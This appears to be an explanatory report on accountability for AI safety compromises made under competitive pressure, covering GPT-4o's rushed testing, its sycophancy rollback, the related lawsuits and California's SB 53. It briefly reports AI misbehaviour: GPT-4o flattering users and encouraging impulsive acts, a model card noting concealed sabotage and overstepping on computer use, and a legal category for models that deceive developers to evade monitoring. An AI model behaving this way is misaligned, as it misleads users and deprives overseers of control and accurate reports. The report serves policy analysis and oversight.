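# Accountability of AI developers for safety compromises made under competitive pressure

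## What a safety compromise is, and what accountability requires

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Each company decides for itself when a new model is ready for release. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both test their models for dangerous abilities before release and publish rules on what has to happen when a test finds one. But a competitor may launch a comparable model within weeks, and a developer that fears coming second can shorten the tests, weaken a safeguard, hold back a report, or release a model that its own staff regard as risky.

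Such decisions raise two separate questions: whether developers should disclose the compromises they make under commercial pressure, and whether anyone should have to answer for releasing a model that the developer knew to be risky, when no electorate chose the people who decided. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on the company's own scale. Publishing the rating warned the public but did not, by itself, give anyone the power to question the decision to release the model.

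### From training to release

Language models are usually trained in two broad stages. Anthropic's summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model, describes pretraining on large and varied datasets, which gave the model its command of language, followed by further training. The later stage shapes behaviour, such as which instructions the model follows and which requests it refuses.

A company can use a model heavily before any customer sees it, so some risks begin inside the company before any launch. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps by itself). The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

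OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the steps between testing and launch. It is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and which safeguards each level of risk requires. OpenAI tests for three kinds of dangerous ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. It is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It reaches "Critical" if it opens a new route with no precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company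 leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At launch, OpenAI publishes a system card, the developer's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. These rules date from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting them.

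A developer can compromise safety at every step. The clearest example is cutting test time, since testers with one week will find fewer dangerous abilities than testers with six. OpenAI gives more frequent releases as one reason for wanting tests that suit a faster schedule, with deeper checks from time to time. Such tests may be good, but an outsider cannot easily tell an efficient test from a hurried one. The leadership may also overrule its advisers on safeguards, and the wording of thresholds leaves room for lenient readings. In biology, for instance, a model counts as High if it gives "meaningful" help to a person with only basic technical training who wants to make a known threat, and somebody has to decide what is meaningful. A company can also move safety staff or computing power to product work, so that nobody is left to run a test that the rules still require. Finally, it may publish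 the system card late, with little detail, or not at all.

### Compromise, judgement and mistake

A safety compromise is a decision to accept more risk than the developer's own rules, the advice it received or its earlier practice would have allowed. An outsider can apply this definition without first working out how much risk is right. However, a developer with lax rules has little to compromise, so the definition is strictest for the companies that promised most. Including earlier practice partly corrects this, because the definition then also covers a developer that relaxes a rule shortly before it would have applied.

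A developer can accept a risk without compromising on safety, because every powerful model carries some risk and every release depends on someone judging that the remaining risk is tolerable. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that some misaligned behaviours (actions that go against what the developer or user intended) had increased over the previous model, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage and a tendency to overstep when operating a computer. Anthropic concluded that none "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". Others can dispute that judgement, but it would be a compromise if, for example, the company's own advisers had recommended against release and the leadership had overruled them. A system card alone will seldom show whether a release involved such a compromise or only a disputable judgement.

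Mistakes differ from both because nobody decides to accept the risk. A developer makes a mistake, possibly a terrible one, if it releases a model in good faith after a faulty test fails to detect a dangerous ability. A manager who refuses a tester's request for two more weeks because a rival launches on Thursday is making a compromise, even if the model turns out to be harmless. In practice the categories overlap, since a rushed team makes more errors, and a mistake at launch may result from a compromise over staffing a year earlier.

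### Competitive pressure in a two-company table

Competitive pressure is the expected loss of customers, money, staff or influence if a rival releases first. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years, and argues that developers must outpace competitors to profit from it. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, predicts that firms will release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable.

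An invented example shows how two companies can end up there without either wanting to. Companies A and B each have a model ready and can test it for another month or release it now. The market is worth $100 million. If they release at the same time they split it equally; if one releases first, it takes 80 and leaves 20. Each early release also carries some chance of an accident that would turn customers and lawmakers against the whole industry. Averaged over that chance, each early release costs each company 20, whichever of them caused the accident. In millions of dollars, the results are:

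| | B tests another month | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests another month** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A releases now** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

If B waits, A earns 50 by waiting and 60 by releasing. If B releases, A earns nothing by waiting and 10 by releasing. Either way, A earns 10 more by releasing, and the same holds for B. So both release and earn 10 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had waited. This is a collective action problem, a term that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) takes from earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues. In such a problem, everyone would do better by cooperating, but each party believes it is in its own interest to defect. The table does not include the harm to the public.

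In this example, releasing early brings a company $30 million in extra sales and adds $20 million in expected accident costs, for a net gain of $10 million. A penalty for early release with an expected cost above $10 million would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. A $100 million fine with a one-in-twenty chance of being enforced has an expected cost of only $5 million, so the company would still gain by releasing early.

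The numbers may be different in real markets. A company would no longer be tempted to release early if the expected accident cost to it were more than 30. According to another comment in the *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* study, developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, because they fear the backlash. Some behavioural evidence points the other way, though it comes from a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing the race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Formal race models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) show when a leading firm would pause.

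### Bovens's definition, applied to a release

Mark Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, the sense in which "accountable" is often a word of praise, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which one party can call another to account. An outsider can check only the mechanism. Its standard definition comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written about European Union officials. The paper defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

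The actor in a release decision may be the company, its chief executive, or the particular leaders who accepted or rejected the safety advice. Choosing among them is hard when many people each contributed a little. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a board, a regulator, a court or investors. Bovens had in mind governments, where voters delegate power to a parliament, the parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each answers to whoever delegated the power. No such chain connects voters to the leadership of an AI company. The definition still applies, because a forum need not have appointed the actor, just as a court does not appoint the defendants it tries.

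The actor has to give the explanation to a specific forum and feel obliged to do so. A system card that a company publishes to the world at a time of its own choosing meets neither condition, however candid it is. The forum must then be able to ask further questions, such as why testing took one week when the previous model had six, who asked for more time, and who refused.

Judging a developer's conduct requires a standard. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, treats standards as a separate element of accountability and holds that accountability exists only when all of its elements are present. For a release, the nearest standard is often the developer's own safety framework, which the developer can rewrite. A statute is a firmer standard because the developer cannot change it alone.

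Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. A forum that looks into a release and approves it has still held the developer to account. The consequence may be a fine, a lost job, a blocked release or damaging publicity, and another body may impose it, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and a parliament acts on it. Without possible consequences, the developer is only supplying information, without commitment.

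By this test OpenAI's board committee is a forum, at least on paper. But the actor, the forum and the standards all belong to one company, and the people a dangerous model might hurt have no part in the process. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that those who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. A developer may also face several forums with different demands, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to persuade Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models pose no unacceptable risk. An investor and a regulator could judge the same delayed launch in opposite ways.

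### Responsibility, liability and transparency

Moral responsibility is about whether a person deserves blame or credit, and it needs no forum. An engineer who hides a bad test result is to blame even if nobody ever finds out. People can also claim responsibility without submitting to anyone. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used those words in October 2026 to defend his company's record. He was replying at length to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which is more than many executives do. But Calvin could not compel him to answer, or impose any consequence if he found the answer inadequate.

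Legal liability is a duty to pay, stop or accept punishment. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats it as one part of accountability, but either can exist without the other. A company that settles a lawsuit may pay without explaining anything, and a minister who resigns after questions in parliament has answered for a decision without owing any money. The difference matters because some people, including President Trump in Mills' account, say companies that fail to make their products safe will face civil or criminal liability. A claim for damages normally requires an injured party, so a developer that releases a product recklessly would not normally face one if nobody was harmed, even though it took the same risk.

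Transparency means that outsiders can see what happened. A forum has nothing to examine without it, but Bovens holds that transparency is not enough for accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A developer that announced every safety compromise it made would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if somebody could then question it and act on the answers.

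### Four questions for any case

To judge a particular release, an outsider has to find out four things:

1. What did the developer give up?
2. What ties that decision to competition?
3. Whom did the developer tell, and when?
4. Who bore a consequence?

The link to competition is usually the hardest part to prove. Unlike test periods, publication dates and penalties, a motive may leave no record. Proving the link also means showing that the developer would have tested longer, or kept the safeguard, if no rival had been close. Timing is suggestive evidence at best. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical newsletter piece, sets the company's policy changes beside its rising valuation but concedes that an outsider can see the dates and not what happened inside the company.

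Statements by staff provide limited evidence of safety compromises. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. In November 2026 unnamed employees told Axios they feared that their leaders would put profit before safety, which is an allegation about what executives might do. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that OpenAI replied by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and that Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

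Commercial motives can also be suspected behind decisions that favor safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that Amodei answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, and remarked that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the developers' safety warnings are sincere, but also sees commercial interests at work, because cheaper rivals threaten the companies that issue them. If a rival's presence can explain both a rushed launch and a call for caution, it proves little about either. Better evidence would be an internal message that moves a launch date because of a competitor, testimony under oath, or a published rule that names rivals as a reason to relax a safeguard. Of these, outsiders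 can read only the published rule without help from an insider or a body with the power to demand documents.

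## GPT-4o: shortened testing, a withdrawn update and the lawsuits

The public first learned about OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, the model it launched in May 2024 to power ChatGPT, from insiders. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported on how little time the safety team had for its tests, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter spoke to the newspaper anonymously because they feared retaliation.

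### One week of tests in May 2024

According to these people, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet it. The protocol was part of an early version of the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply it. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

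The employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the company treated its own protocol as an afterthought. The Post did not report that the leadership ignored any dangerous test result.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the newspaper that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, which runs the tests for catastrophic risks, confirmed to the newspaper that the evaluations took one week. He said that this was enough time to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

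He also said that in April he saw that time would be short and agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The plan protected against a bad result in the newest version, but it also let OpenAI keep its launch date regardless of the test results.

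OpenAI admits that it squeezed the testing into a single week, but disputes that this made the testing inadequate. Whether this was a safety compromise depends mostly on the advice the leaders received. The Post did not identify a written rule that OpenAI broke, and the new framework was too recent to offer much earlier practice for comparison. However, if the anonymous accounts are right, the leaders kept to the schedule despite employees' objections.

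The evidence of competitive pressure is weaker. The Post's sources blamed a date set by OpenAI's leaders and named no rival. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, before the May tests. Their accounts support a general charge that OpenAI put products first, but don't show that it would have tested GPT-4o for longer if no competitor had been close.

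OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously, but the pledge was voluntary. The public learned of the shortened tests from a leak two months after the launch. Held said the company would allow more time for testing in future. The Post reported no penalty for anyone who set or approved the schedule.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI itself disclosed most of what is publicly known about the next episode. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. The model praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

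OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault arose. In one stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, the developer scores them with several "reward signals", and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often reward agreement, so the new signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

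Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and people seemed to like the model in an A/B test, in which a small share of users receives the new version. But some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the checks that a model must pass before launch did not include a test for it.

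OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI reversed the decision quickly. Staff monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was therefore in full use for about three days, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

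### What OpenAI's two accounts admit

OpenAI published two explanations within days of each other. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised better training, more testing by users and more control over the model's personality. It did not mention the expert testers, so a reader would have concluded that OpenAI had made a technical error that nobody noticed before the launch.

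The second account, of 2 May, corrected that impression by disclosing the testers' doubts, the decision to launch despite them and the lack of a test for sycophancy. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. The software developer Simon Willison had called the first post "relatively thin", but in *2nd May 2025* he welcomed the second and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the analysis engineers write after a service fails (Willison, 2025).

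The praise is fair, since few companies volunteer that they considered holding back a product and made the wrong choice. An embarrassing admission also deserves more trust than a denial. But OpenAI left out most of what a forum would ask about. It wrote "we" throughout and named nobody who took or approved the decision. It did not say how many testers had doubts or whether any had asked for a delay. Neither account mentions a competitor or a deadline, which may mean that competition played no part, or that OpenAI preferred to leave it out. Outsiders could not find out which, and neither account went to a body that could require an answer.

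By OpenAI's own account, the launch falls between a compromise and a mistake. Its leaders knew of a warning and went ahead, but the warning was vague and the tests contradicted it. A stronger case for calling it a compromise would need evidence that someone recognised the danger, or asked for more time and was refused.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, some of them about suicide. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed by the lawyer Jay Edelson and colleagues, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him harmful information, and that the fault goes back to the launch of GPT-4o.

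The Raines' account of the launch goes well beyond the Post's. They allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new version of its Gemini model on 14 May, and so moved the launch of GPT-4o from later in the year to 13 May. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If this is true, OpenAI compromised safety in direct response to a competitor.

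OpenAI's representative confirmed only the single week to the Post. The newspaper did not report that OpenAI had planned months of tests, that Google's event had moved the date, or that Altman had overruled anyone. The Raines make these claims "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what plaintiffs believe to be true but do not know first-hand. The complaint cites no document or witness for Altman's motive, only the two dates.

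The Raines found better evidence about the tests in OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5. The card, released in August 2025, included new results for GPT-4o. The model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly in 100 percent of cases when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but in 73.5 percent of cases in conversations of several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although people use it for long conversations.

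In their complaint, the Raines also quote OpenAI's admission about sycophancy to support a broader claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to flatter users and keep them talking. Adam died two weeks before the April update, so that update cannot have contributed to his death.

They rely on three main legal theories:

- **Product defect.** A maker is liable for a defective design even if it took care. In California a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits.
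- **Failure to warn.** A maker must warn of dangers that it knew about, or could have known about given the science of the time. The Raines argue that parents received no adequate warning about emotional dependence on ChatGPT.
- **Negligence.** The plaintiffs must show that OpenAI owed users reasonable care and fell short of it. The hurried launch matters most here, because it concerns the company's conduct.

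The parents also sue for wrongful death and unfair business practices. They seek punitive damages, which require proof that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety.

OpenAI denies liability. The central claim in its November 2025 answer is that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ChatGPT misuse*. The company argued that Adam had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used the product. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also said Adam had broken its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice on suicide or self-harm, and that his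 parents had quoted his conversations selectively. Edelson called the response "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

The Raines' case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined it with eleven other suits over ChatGPT so that one judge could manage them all (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over. By late July there were about two dozen such suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product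 liability cases*, 2026). The litigation may last for years, and as of August no trial had tested the Raines' claims about the launch or the cause of Adam's death.

The suit has already had some effect without a ruling. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes. According to Thubron, the company later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but relaxed some other mental health restrictions a month later.

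### What a plaintiff must prove about causation

A plaintiff must prove that the product or the company's conduct caused the harm. In California, it is usually enough that it was a "substantial factor", meaning it contributed more than trivially, even if it was not the only cause. Evidence that Adam was already at risk therefore helps OpenAI but does not settle causation, because the jury could find that ChatGPT made a dangerous situation worse.

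Proving that the *shortened testing* caused the death is much harder. The Raines would have to show that more time would have revealed the fault, that OpenAI would then have corrected it or delayed the launch, and that a corrected model would probably have prevented the death. The first step is doubtful because the week of tests that the Post described was for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and more time on those tests might have revealed nothing about distressed teenagers. If OpenAI was testing with single questions when it needed long conversations, six more weeks of the same tests would not have helped, although red teamers with more time might have tried longer conversations. OpenAI could also point out that it updated GPT-4o several times in the eleven months between the launch and Adam's death.

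The product defect claim avoids most of this difficulty, since the Raines can win it by showing that the design was unsafe and contributed to the death. But the jury could then award substantial damages without deciding whether competitive pressure led OpenAI to launch the model when it did.

Plaintiffs must also prove causation separately for each injured person. Two suits concern a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit over the man's death merely because a state court was hearing the suit over his mother's. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that the cause of one death was not necessarily the cause of the other. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either. In a suit over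 the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### How document production can reveal a compromise

A lawsuit can bring out facts about a launch long before a verdict. During discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Lawyers for other families predicted in their petition to the San Francisco Superior Court that the ChatGPT cases would involve terabytes of electronic data and testimony from many company witnesses.

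The useful records on the GPT-4o launch would be the original test plan, the messages changing the date, any requests for more time, and what the Safety Advisory Group received before it gave its advice. A message from April 2024 mentioning Google's event would support the Raines' central allegation, while a launch plan that had named 13 May since the winter would badly weaken it. System cards would not normally include either record.

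Discovery can also reveal who made the decision. The Raines are suing up to ten unnamed employees who allegedly took part in shortening the tests, and up to ten unnamed investors who allegedly pressed for an early release. They intend to add the names when they learn them. This is a practical response to the problem of many hands, the difficulty of blaming one person among many contributors.

A different lawsuit against OpenAI shows how revealing private records can be. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued over the company's move away from its non-profit origins, and his evidence included the diary of another co-founder, Greg Brockman. In January 2026 a federal judge sent fraud and other claims to trial. She found that one reading of the circumstantial evidence, including the diary, supported the fraud claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How OpenAI May Face a Day of Reckoning in the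 Tort Lawsuit* (2026). She ruled only that the evidence was strong enough for a trial.

The public may still see little of what the lawyers find. Adam Raine's full chat logs are under seal, and companies often ask courts to protect commercial documents. A settlement can end a case before any witness testifies in open court. In the coordinated cases, the February order barred motions to force the release of documents during the pause, although the parties still had to negotiate over existing disputes.

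Lawsuits also work better for some risks than for others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces reinforce liability when a product harms its users, but that neither disciplines companies enough for catastrophic accidents that harm others. One reason is that a company cannot pay for damage greater than its assets, so it has less reason to fear the largest losses. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and he favours compulsory insurance for such disasters, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about assets is standard economics. The GPT-4o tests that OpenAI hurried in May 2024 were meant to prevent catastrophes, the kind of harm for which a later lawsuit is least useful.

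### The suits by US states

State governments can sue without tracing one person's death to one decision. Consumer protection laws generally allow an attorney general to act against misleading product claims and seek penalties for each violation. If OpenAI told the public that it had tested ChatGPT adequately, a court may have to examine what testing it did.

Florida sued first, in June 2026. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida's attorney general also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians. In April, the attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in the Florida State University shooting. *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* (Free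 Press Journal) reports that OpenAI has denied that its products were connected to those allegations.

Eight more states sued separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing and weakened safeguards to raise revenue, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. They also call ChatGPT a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the health or safety of a community. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

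At a press conference, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, linked the alleged harm to competition when she accused technology companies of using children as "lab rats in a race to be the first". A general desire for users or revenue is weaker evidence of that link than a launch date moved because of Google. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, complained that AI companies are "asked to police themselves".

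OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" and would keep improving them, but conceded that no system is perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, but the states do not consider this sufficient proof that the product is now safe. California filed a separate suit in November over the hacking incident of July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The eight states have yet to prove their allegations, and private plaintiffs continue to sue. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits two days after the eight states sued.

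## Late and missing safety reports, and the California law that made reporting a duty

The lawsuits over GPT-4o began more than a year after the model's launch. A system card published on release day lets outsiders examine a model far sooner. In 2025 American developers published system cards only by choice or because they had promised to, and two released leading models without one. In 2026 California made publication a legal duty for the largest companies.

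### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

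The commitments set a deadline for the frameworks but none for reports on individual models. They were voluntary, and the governments created no body to enforce them. Many companies published frameworks, though often thin ones. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

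### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025. It published the model card (Google's term for a system card) three weeks later, on 16 April. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But paying subscribers could use the model from the start.

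The card was six pages long and gave little detail about tests for dangerous abilities. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it meagre and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

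Doshi also told TechCrunch that Google had sped up its launches to keep pace with the industry. This statement links the release schedule to competition, and most similar cases lack evidence of such a link. But it does not explain the missing model card, because a company of Google's size could have written a six-page document before the launch.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless. He conceded that the other leading developers had faults too, but said that they at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made a similar complaint. Both men worked for competitors of xAI, although their employers did publish the kind of document they were asking for. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok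 4 for dangerous capabilities. Since xAI had not published the results, outsiders had only his word for it. The company posted a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

Google and xAI had critics but no forum in Bovens's sense. The governments behind the Seoul commitments could not demand a model card or penalise a company for failing to publish one. The British parliamentarians could ask for an explanation, but the companies had no legal duty that they could enforce.

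### What California's SB 53 requires

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced the narrower SB 53. The new bill left out third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Early drafts would have let the state's attorney general write rules on the law's key definitions. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

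The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have the heaviest duties, and only they face financial penalties for poor reporting. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents.

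A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and follow it. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information meets this requirement. The company may black out trade secrets or details that would endanger security if published, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

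A rule like California's SB 53 would have made it harder for Google to defend its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law exempts a developer from reporting only if it shares the model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. A release that the developer called experimental while selling access to it would probably not qualify.

Every three months, normally, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

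The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The act's threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

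Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

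The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

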